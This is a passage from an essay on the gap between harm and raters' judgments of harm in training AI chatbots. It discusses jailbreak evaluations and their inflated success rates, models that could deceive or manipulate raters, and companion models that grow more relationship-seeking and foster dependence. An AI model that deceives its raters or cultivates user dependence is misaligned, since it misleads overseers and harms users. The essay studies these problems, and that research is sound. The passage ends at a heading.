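If the raters know about the interaction but guess its size badly, *b* is 0 and σ might be 10. The expected squared error is then 100 for one rater and only 1 for the average of a hundred. If none of them knows about the interaction, they all leave out the 30 points, and the expected squared error is 1,000 for one rater and 901 for the average of a hundred. Adding more raters tends to bring their average closer to zero harm. Replacing ten of the hundred with pharmacists would raise the expected average to only 3, and a majority would still approve the reply.

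The gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found between their two questions is an example of an effect that pooling does not remove, because each figure they compared was already an average over 20 people.

A *predicted verdict*, such as a reward model's score, is an estimate of what raters would say, so it tends to reproduce the errors they share. An *assisted verdict* is one that a rater gives after seeing advice, often from an AI model. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States faced four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, including outcome bias. They got no AI advice, advice if they clicked for it, advice by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce bias, but its effect depended on its design and on the bias. An assistant could correct all hundred raters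 at once by mentioning the drug interaction, or give them all the same new error by wrongly saying that the herb is safe.

### False alarms

Tests of *jailbreaks*, attempts to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, are a common source of false alarms. A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success will include answers that are vague, wrong or off the subject. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated evaluators of the time greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judges, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. More recently, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the success rate of one kind of attack at 96.0% with one evaluator and 2.7% with another.

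A useless answer to a dangerous question doesn't help anyone do damage. But it may show that the model doesn't reliably refuse such questions, and its next answer might be more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

Harmless text can also get a bad verdict because of its dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model changed its prediction when the same material appeared in African American Language. One example declines to promote "harmful and discriminatory ideas", and the version that begins "It go against ma values" is no more dangerous. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. Reward models scored isolated words specific to the dialect above those specific to standard American English, but they penalised the dialect in some full passages, depending on the task and the model. A low reward can also mean that a reply seems poorly written,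 so these results don't establish how often human raters call the dialect offensive.

False alarms are harder to identify when the feared harm would be rare and enormous. Suppose a model explains a laboratory technique for working with viruses, and a rater calls the reply harmful because it would help a novice make a virus. Hong and colleagues tested whether such help works in a trial between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

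The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no significant help. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents.

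In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the virologists and those of the superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. Every group's median was too high, so pooling the 77 forecasts couldn't remove the error. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although with only 17 of them this could be chance.

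The trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI had no large effect on the full sequence.

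The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. The newest ones it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived during its last weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Later users may also be better at getting help from a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the trial directly addressed only the threat of novices doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and did not address teams of experts designing something new. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models helped novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks, and that these novices beat experts on several benchmarks.

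So the rater who objects to the explanation of the virus technique may overestimate what a novice could have done with it in 2025 and still be right that the model should refuse. The explanation does no harm for nearly everyone who asks, but a very small chance of helping to start an epidemic could outweigh the benefit to many students. Experts can err in either direction when they judge such risks. The median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but when the researchers checked, models had already done so.

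## Whether harm is what an ideal judge would call harmful

A developer could admit that the hundred raters who approved the St John's wort reply got it wrong, and still hold that harm is ultimately a matter of human judgment. They got it wrong, on this view, because better-placed people would have judged differently. The view suggests an argument that would close the gap between being harmful and being judged harmful:

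1. Harm answers to human concerns.
2. The verdicts that people give under good conditions settle what answers to human concerns.
3. Raters work under conditions close to the good ones.
4. So raters' verdicts settle what is harmful.

If the argument worked, "harmful" and "judged harmful" would have nearly the same extension, and developers could read harm straight off their data.

### Human concerns and human verdicts

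The first premise is true in at least one sense. If people didn't care about pain, health or friendship, they would have little use for the idea of a harmful reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of rational wolves that live alone and would have no reason to want the friendship of other wolves. So the value of friendship depends partly on what humans are like.

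But something can depend on people without depending on their verdicts. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on human livers, and another species might eat it safely, but people's opinions about the mushroom don't change whether it is poisonous. Likewise, the harm to the warfarin patient may depend on her pain or her desires without depending on what anyone thinks of the reply. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, which gives verdicts their authority.

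### Which way the "because" runs

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love the action because it is pious, whereas Euthyphro thinks their love is what makes it pious.

The same disagreement can arise about an ideal judge, an imagined rater who is fully informed, careful and free of manipulation. Suppose everyone agrees that a reply is harmful if and only if she would call it harmful. She might call it harmful because it is, having seen that the herb weakened the warfarin and a clot followed, or it might be harmful because she would call it so. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls the first sort of judgment *extension-tracking* and the second *extension-determining*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains.

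The second premise requires the judge's verdicts to determine what is harmful. A judge who only tracks harm gives us excellent evidence of it, as a good thermometer does of temperature, but her verdicts don't make anything harmful. Johansson and Risberg's nearly omniscient being, for example, tracks Robin's pain perfectly but causes none of it.

Colour shows why someone might take Euthyphro's side. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) defines a *response-dependent* account as one that identifies a property with the disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. Mark Johnston, who coined the term, suggested that to be red is to be disposed to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red on this account, because it would look red in daylight, and a colour-blind person who calls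 it brown is mistaken. So a defender of response-dependence about harm can accept that the reply harmed the patient before anyone noticed.

Roderick Firth proposed the best-known ethical theory of this kind in 1952. On his view, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

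Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that we can't tell how such an observer would react or why its reactions should bind us. He prefers a judge based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who knows the facts that matter to the case and has no stake in it. People imagine this spectator after noticing that their neighbours often judge in ignorance or out of self-interest. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and argued that defenders of the trade were misinformed about them. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change, but the case illustrates how someone could come to see that his whole society was wrong.

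Even under this modest theory, actual raters have no authority of their own. Ben-Moshe says that if a community isn't under the right conditions, its responses don't set the standard, individually or collectively. For example, a hundred approvals from people who don't know about the drug interaction wouldn't set the standard.

Philosophers also disagree about whether response-dependence is a feature of concepts or of properties. Two different concepts can refer to the same property, as the concepts of water and H₂O do. Philip Pettit suggests that our responses to colour may only fix which property the word "red" refers to. If "harmful" works like this, ideal verdicts would fix which property the word refers to, but that property could be independent of verdicts, such as a loss of welfare. Ásta (2010), in *Siding with euthyphro*, argues for a stronger link, in which a response-dependent concept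 can show, under certain assumptions, that people's responses confer the property. The second premise needs a link of this kind.

### Describing good conditions without the answer

If "good conditions" means whatever makes a judge right about harm, the second premise is true but empty. *Response-Dependence Theories* therefore requires a description of the conditions that doesn't simply guarantee the response. Wright's version of this requirement starts from the formula

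$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F),$$

where *C* states that a person *S* is judging under good conditions. He holds that *S*'s verdicts determine what is *F* only if the formula passes four tests:

- anyone who has the concept *F* can know that the formula is true just by reflecting on it;
- *C* describes the conditions in substance, and doesn't amount to "whatever it takes to be right";
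- *C* doesn't presuppose any facts about which things are *F*;
- no better explanation exists for the formula's passing the other three tests.

Wright thinks red passes this test because the ideal conditions for judging whether an object is red can be described without presupposing its colour. The judge is an attentive person with normal sight, looking at a nearby object in full view, in the light of a cloudy summer noon.

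Being pear-shaped fails the test. To judge an object's shape, a person has to look at it from several sides, which works only if the shape stays the same while she walks around it. Whether it stays the same is itself a fact about its shape. Wright suggests placing several people around the object at once, but a measurement could still show that they were all wrong. We know from experience, not from the concept of shape, that careful looking usually agrees with measurement.

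Pain passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because people's direct knowledge of their own pains provides another explanation. The patient's thumbs-down on an unwelcome joke about her illness is reliable for a similar reason, but it doesn't make the joke unwelcome.

Wright's moral example is the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge has to know Jones's motives and the remark's consequences, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. She also has to be morally suitable, which means having the right principles or sentiments. But we can't tell who has the right principles without relying on moral facts, and a judge who has such principles is more or less guaranteed to be right. The example therefore fails the second and third tests.

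The harm in the warfarin case resembles shape more than colour. Suppose a doctor reads the St John's wort reply carefully and calls it harmless. A blood test or a scan of the patient's leg could still show that she was wrong. Suppose we then gave her those results and every other fact about the patient. If those facts included that the reply left the patient worse off, we would have given her the answer. Otherwise she would still have to work out how the patient would have fared without the reply, and then weigh the improvement in mood against the clot.

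How the patient would have fared is a question about causes, and nobody's verdict is likely to settle it. A verdict is more likely to settle how bad a clot is compared with weeks of low mood, since that may well depend on human responses, perhaps the patient's own. The second premise could therefore be true of this weighing and false of everything else. But the hundred raters went wrong because they didn't know about the clot, not because they weighed it badly.

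The judge's verdict may also make the definition circular. W. D. Ross pointed out that admiring something involves thinking it good, so defining "good" as "worthy of admiration" uses "good" in its own definition. Defining "harmful" as "what an ideal judge would call harmful" is more openly circular. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows what happens when someone tries to use such a definition. Suppose the good is whatever you would believe to be good if you had full information. You get full information and ask whether pleasure is good. The answer depends on whether you would believe it is good with full information. Since you now have full information, it depends on whether you do believe it, which is what you were trying to decide.

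Defenders can avoid the circle by starting from a response that doesn't contain the concept, such as a desire or a simple emotion. Others, including John McDowell and David Wiggins, accept the circle and argue that a circular account can still be informative. Wright similarly sees no problem in using "red" on both sides of his formula, because he isn't trying to reduce redness to anything else. These replies may be enough for a theory of value, but they don't help a developer much. A rater who ticks "harmful" gives her a judgment, not a desire, and a circular account doesn't tell her which raters to trust unless she already knows something about harm.

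David Enoch raises a different problem by asking why anyone should idealise the judge at all. We trust a working watch because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Someone who thinks the judge's verdicts make things harmful can't give that kind of reason for trusting an ideal judge. Ben-Moshe answers that people already discount judgments from those who lack the facts or have a stake in the case, and that the impartial spectator extends this practice. This explains why an idealised judge isn't an arbitrary choice. Still, the obvious reason to prefer the pharmacist in the warfarin case is that she knows what the herb does.

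### When good conditions change the case

Defining something by what someone *would* judge can also go wrong when creating good conditions for judging changes the facts. Philosophers call this the *conditional fallacy*. In an example from the blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), my idealised self would believe "I am ideal", but that doesn't mean I ought to believe it.

Wright designed his formula to avoid problems like the following. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Anyone who wants to judge its colour has to turn on the light, and the chameleon then turns green to match the carpet. Since it would look green in good light, a simple response-dependent account implies that it was green in the dark.

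The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose a chatbot gives the warfarin patient a vague answer about whether her medicines are safe together, and she lies awake for weeks worrying. If we ask what she would say about her situation with full information, we have to imagine a patient who knows the answer, sleeps well and reports no harm, even though the actual patient lost weeks of sleep.

One repair is to separate the judge from the patient. A fully informed adviser looks at what happened to the worried, uninformed woman and says that the answer harmed her. Wright's own repair puts the good conditions at the front of the formula, so that it links facts to verdicts only where those conditions hold. The formula then no longer implies that the chameleon was green in the dark, but it also implies nothing else about the chameleon's colour there.

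This would seriously limit a theory of harm. If *C* requires Firth's ideal observer, no rater has ever met it, so the formula doesn't settle whether any reply in a developer's data is harmful. A defender could extend the formula to cases where bringing in a judge would have changed nothing relevant. But that assumes the reply was already harmful or harmless before anyone judged it, just as saying that the chameleon would have kept its colour assumes that it had a colour before anyone looked.

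### The demon's threat

Some philosophers ask what people have reason to feel or think, rather than what they would. On a *fitting attitude* theory, the funny is what merits amusement, so even normal people in standard conditions can laugh at something that isn't funny. On a similar theory of harm, a reply would be harmful if it merited the verdict "harmful".

This leads to what philosophers call the *wrong kind of reason* problem. In *Reasons or fittingness first* (2017), Cosker Rowland imagines an evil demon that will punish us if we don't admire it. We then have sufficient reason to admire the demon, but it isn't good. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen note in *The strike of the demon* (2004) that we can also have reasons not to favour valuable things. For example, if wanting to be happy makes people less likely to become happy, they have a reason not to want happiness, even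 though it is desirable.

Suppose the demon will poison a city's water unless the ideal judge calls the St John's wort reply harmless. The judge then has an excellent reason to call it harmless, but the patient still has her clot. A data company could create a milder version of this incentive by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority. A rater who knows about the herb but expects everyone else to approve the reply would then have a reason to approve it too.

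The usual defence is that the threat isn't a reason to admire the demon. Jonathan Way argues in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* that it is a reason to want to value the demon and to get oneself to do so. Some philosophers treat Pascal's wager similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* notes. The rewards of believing in God might be a reason to try to believe, but they aren't evidence that God exists. Likewise, the judge has a reason to say that the reply is harmless but no reason to think so.

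This seems right about sincere belief. But to use it in a definition of harm, a defender has to separate reasons that bear on whether the reply is harmful from other reasons, without relying on the notion of harm. Developers have a more practical problem, because they collect ticks on a form, and fear of losing work can influence a tick as easily as the facts about warfarin can.

### Idealised approval as a target for AI

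Researchers have also used idealised judgment in proposals for what an AI system should aim at. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, describes such a system in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an article on a website about AI alignment. An AI agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

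$$a^*=\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)].$$

Hugh's ratings can be hypothetical, and the imagined Hugh can have much more time than the real one, as well as powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes the target as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version must define both the operator and reflection.

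Christiano's proposal doesn't depend on the second premise. He tells Hugh to rate an action higher if Hugh expects it to have better consequences, so the rating is an estimate of how good the consequences will be. He also points out that an ideal chess player would make moves that are actually good, whereas Arthur makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. Unless Hugh gets help or judges Arthur's thinking in small steps, the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

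How Hugh uses the scale matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests a very bad rating for a collapse and only a small penalty for needless caution. If stopping at a safe bridge earned 0.995, stopping would beat crossing. A record of which of two replies turned out better has the same weakness as the 1-or-0 scale, because advice that slightly helps 99 patients and gives one a clot would win 99 comparisons out of 100.

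Christiano worries about idealising Hugh too far. A person who thought for very long might stop caring about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano prefers something like what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. A few hours would probably be enough to judge the St John's wort reply, since a general rater with an internet connection could find the warnings about warfarin. It might not be enough to identify a harm that nobody has documented yet.

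Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described a much more ambitious target for a future AI. His definition, quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is based on what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, thought more quickly, had characters closer to the ones they hope to have, and had "grown up farther together". It relies on these extrapolated wishes where they converge and don't interfere with one another. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as combining the views that the whole human species might reach after reflection, and contrasts it with programming an AI to make people happy.

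This target consists of wishes about the world, not verdicts on outputs, and it could appeal to either side of the Euthyphro dispute. Someone on Socrates' side could hope that wiser people would recognise what is good, while someone on Euthyphro's side could hold that their agreement makes it good. Both would have to worry whether the wishes converge. Learning more can change what people want as well as how they pursue it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a very large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation, would eventually end up empty.

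Carlsmith doubts that something is valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of her would value it. He asks what full information would require, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that present-day humans can't understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The being replies that creating the puppies would be an extremely serious mistake. It isn't obvious whether Carlsmith should defer to this being or regard it as an alien.

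He also considers a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. We might call this brainwashing, or we might say, as its readers would afterward, that they have discovered a better way to live. The requirement of full information doesn't settle whether an ideal judge should read the novel.

Carlsmith considers using people's actual attitudes to determine how to idealise them. But those attitudes often conflict, and if they were final, nobody could be mistaken about how to idealise. Using the idealised attitudes instead is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, since someone could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips and approving of the brainwashing. A longer procedure doesn't solve the problem either. Even if ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good judge, a hundred copies thinking for a million years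 might correct their mistakes.

He allows that many idealisation procedures might converge, or might agree on enough even without fully converging. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend her life eating bricks. He ends by recommending that we treat idealised selves as advisers whose advice we can accept or reject.

How much these doubts matter for harm depends on the case. Almost any idealised version of the warfarin patient would object to a clot she could easily have avoided. But ideal judges might never agree about a chatbot that persuades someone to value its company more than her friends' company. The second premise would then leave unsettled whether the persuasion harmed her, though a hedonist or an objective-list theorist might still have an answer.

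### What raters fall short of

The third premise, that raters work under nearly good conditions, is the weakest. Raters can't see harms that come later, some tasks exceed their expertise, and a model can deceive or manipulate them. Even under conditions close to ideal, their verdicts may be far from an ideal judge's. A rater could know every fact about the patient, the herb and the reply except that the herb weakens warfarin, and she would still approve the reply.

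So even if the second premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An ideal judge knows about the interaction and calls the reply harmful, so the hundred raters' verdict differs from hers. If the second premise is false, their verdict is still wrong because it doesn't match what happened to the patient. On both views the reply is a missed harm, and a developer has the same reasons to tell raters about drug interactions and to find out how patients fared. But Socrates' side holds that a judge who meets every condition could still be wrong about harm, however unlikely that is, and Euthyphro's side denies it.

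## Harms too small or too late for raters to see

The general raters who approved the St John's wort reply lacked a fact that any pharmacist could have given them, but even experts would miss some harms. Suppose a chatbot keeps a lonely man company every evening for a year, and by the end he has lost touch with his sister. A rater reads one evening's conversation. Even if she is an excellent psychologist and the chatbot hasn't deceived or flattered her, she sees nothing that deserves a bad verdict, because the evidence of harm either doesn't exist yet or is somewhere she can't look.

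A competent rater whom nobody has misled can miss a harm for four reasons:

- A single reply has an effect too small to notice, though many such replies add up.
- The effect comes after the verdict.
- The effect falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the sister.
- The harm comes from something the chatbot never did, such as suggesting that the man call her.

All four apply to the lonely man. In the last, the rater doesn't notice the chatbot's silence about the sister, because on any given evening it had no special reason to bring her up. This differs from omission bias, in which people notice that someone stayed silent and blame them less for it.

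### Harm in steps nobody can feel

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. At first each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button once, which turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

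Suppose each turn adds one unit of suffering. Each torturer used to give one person a thousand turns, and he now gives one turn to each of a thousand people, so he still causes 1,000 units in total.

This sum assumes that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Parfit argues that denying this leads to an absurd result. If a turn that nobody can feel never makes pain worse, then the pain after each turn is no worse than it was before that turn. If "no worse than" carries over from step to step, a thousand turns leave the victim no worse off than none. Parfit therefore thinks imperceptible harms exist. He adds that even if no torturer harms anyone on his own, each still acts wrongly, because together they cause great suffering.

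The main reply is in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He thinks the case is impossible. With no turns the victim says he isn't in pain, and with a thousand he says he is. His answer has to change somewhere, so at least one turn must make a difference he can feel. A torturer who doesn't know which turn that is risks causing that difference.

Kagan calculates this kind of risk using the example of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. There is a 1 in 25 chance that total sales are an exact multiple of 25, in which case a shopper's purchase makes the difference and 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or the suffering of one chicken.

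Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, defends an objection by Julia Nefsky. At some step the victim might say that he feels the same as he did a moment ago, but also that he is now in pain, even though he had just said he wasn't. He can notice a change over many steps without being able to tell neighbouring steps apart. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold somewhere, as Kagan claims, but that the victim need not feel it when he crosses it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that we can't always deny that a single act makes no difference, but that a solution must still explain why the act isn't superfluous.

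Developers can see the problem for raters without settling this dispute. Suppose the victims compare each of the machine's settings with the next and honestly report a tie every time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits those ties gives each setting the same score as its neighbour, so it gives agony the same score as no pain. One comparison between the first setting and the last would expose the mistake. A developer who compares each version of a chatbot only with the version before it could miss a gradual change in the same way.

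Harms that raters can barely detect are also a problem. If a slight harm lowers a reply's Bradley–Terry score by 0.01, raters will prefer the same reply without the harm 50.25% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 300,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from chance, and a small preference for longer or friendlier replies could easily hide the difference.

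Spiekermann considers letting the victims watch a very sensitive voltmeter, which would show each increase in voltage that they can't feel. He is broadly sympathetic to judging harm with such instruments, though he thinks a moral theory would then have to explain why an act is wrong if nobody experiences its effects. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be counting how often it flatters people across thousands of conversations, instead of asking whether a single compliment was excessive.

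The same arithmetic applies to people outside the conversation. In another of Parfit's examples, a commuter drives instead of taking the bus. He saves some time but might delay a hundred other people by twenty seconds each, which adds up to more than half an hour. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot to tailor two hundred job applications may get an interview sooner, but every rival applicant then has a slightly worse chance, and only the user can rate the chatbot's response.

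### The drugs that suppressed irregular beats

Someone who judges a reply the day it is given has to use what she can see now as a sign of how the recipient will fare later. Doctors often do the same with patients, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-documented case where the sign was misleading.

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors thought the beats might lead to fatal rhythms. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals treated them for two decades without trial evidence that this saved lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well. Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that by April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking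 one or the other.

The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients could enter if they had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

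Doctors first tried the drugs openly on 2,309 patients, using portable monitors to check whether the beats went away. Encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, worked for 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. The drug had therefore already worked, by the test doctors relied on, for everyone who got it in the main trial.

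The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the CAST study in April 1989, after an average of ten months of follow-up. The figures come from the *Preliminary report* (1989), except the final count, which is from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
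| All deaths, preliminary | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the preliminary data, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.5. The final figures imply about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

A doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths in her own practice. Among 20 such patients, she would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. Patients who have had heart attacks sometimes die anyway, and every monitor showed her that the treatment was working. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that even the drug companies' earlier data, which covered more than 3,000 patients, gave no indication of the danger. A placebo-controlled trial with half as many patients revealed it in under two years.

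Companies did mislead the doctors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* draws on work by Bennett Holman, who describes how companies promoted the idea that suppressing the beats was enough, although experts disagreed. They funded sympathetic researchers, paid for seminars, and made the matter look settled in their marketing. But even a doctor who ignored all of this couldn't have seen the extra deaths by watching her own patients.

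The result is also limited to patients who had survived a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended it too far, to people with quite different heart conditions.

### Better practice, worse exams

Some AI researchers have measured both what people thought of the help and what it did for them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors based on GPT-4 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). GPT Base worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. GPT Tutor had instructions to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers.

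PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four ninety-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with GPT Base, GPT Tutor or only their usual materials, and then everyone took an exam without help.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than students who had no AI, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. But in the exam, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, although its students didn't do noticeably better than those without AI.

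Bastani and colleagues also asked the students how they thought they had done. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A developer who collected thumbs-up ratings at the end of the practice period would have had no warning about GPT Base, although the exam was only minutes away.

The students' judgement was understandable. Those with GPT Base probably still knew more maths after the lesson than before it, so on the temporal account of harm they may not have been harmed. But they lost the extra learning they would have gained by struggling with the problems themselves, and no student could observe that loss in her own case. The researchers could estimate it only because other classes had practised without AI.

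GPT-4 is now an old model, and four sessions at one school can't show what happens over several years. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", with results in the same direction.

### Companion AI over weeks and months

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial to compare immediate liking with later wellbeing, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from colder and more formal to warmer and more eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed British policy.

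The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with people who had the relationship-avoiding ones. The scales run from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, monthly average | +0.2 (not significant) |
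| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Raters who used these models once would have overestimated how much they would enjoy the warm versions later. Asking them how helpful the model was would have worked better, since the warm versions and the others scored about the same on helpfulness throughout. Kirk and colleagues note that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when the warm versions seem most attractive.

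The trial found no clear effect on health, and its estimates are fairly precise. For emotional health, the plausible range runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. This is good evidence against a large average harm within a month, and also evidence against the benefit people might expect from how the conversations felt. The findings on attachment are more worrying. About 23% of participants increasingly missed the model while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one more such person for every 23 people who used them. This pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it isn't a harm in itself.

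The trial also cannot rule out rare harms. If the five groups were equal in size, about 800 people talked to a relationship-seeking version. A crisis that affected one user in 1,000 would have had a roughly 45% chance of not occurring in this group, but it would affect thousands of people on a service with several million users. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some vulnerable users may come to serious harm.

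GPT-4.1 scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level participants found most engaging. A rater choosing between two replies from the same model would have no reason to notice the trend.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, to a control activity without AI. It found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

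Studies of longer use are less reassuring but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, which the study links to less contact with other people. But users weren't randomly assigned to chatbots, so people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using one. The result is also less certain because 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey. If chatbot use did reduce contact with other people, some friends and relatives also lost company, and the survey didn't include them.

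### Waiting for the outcome

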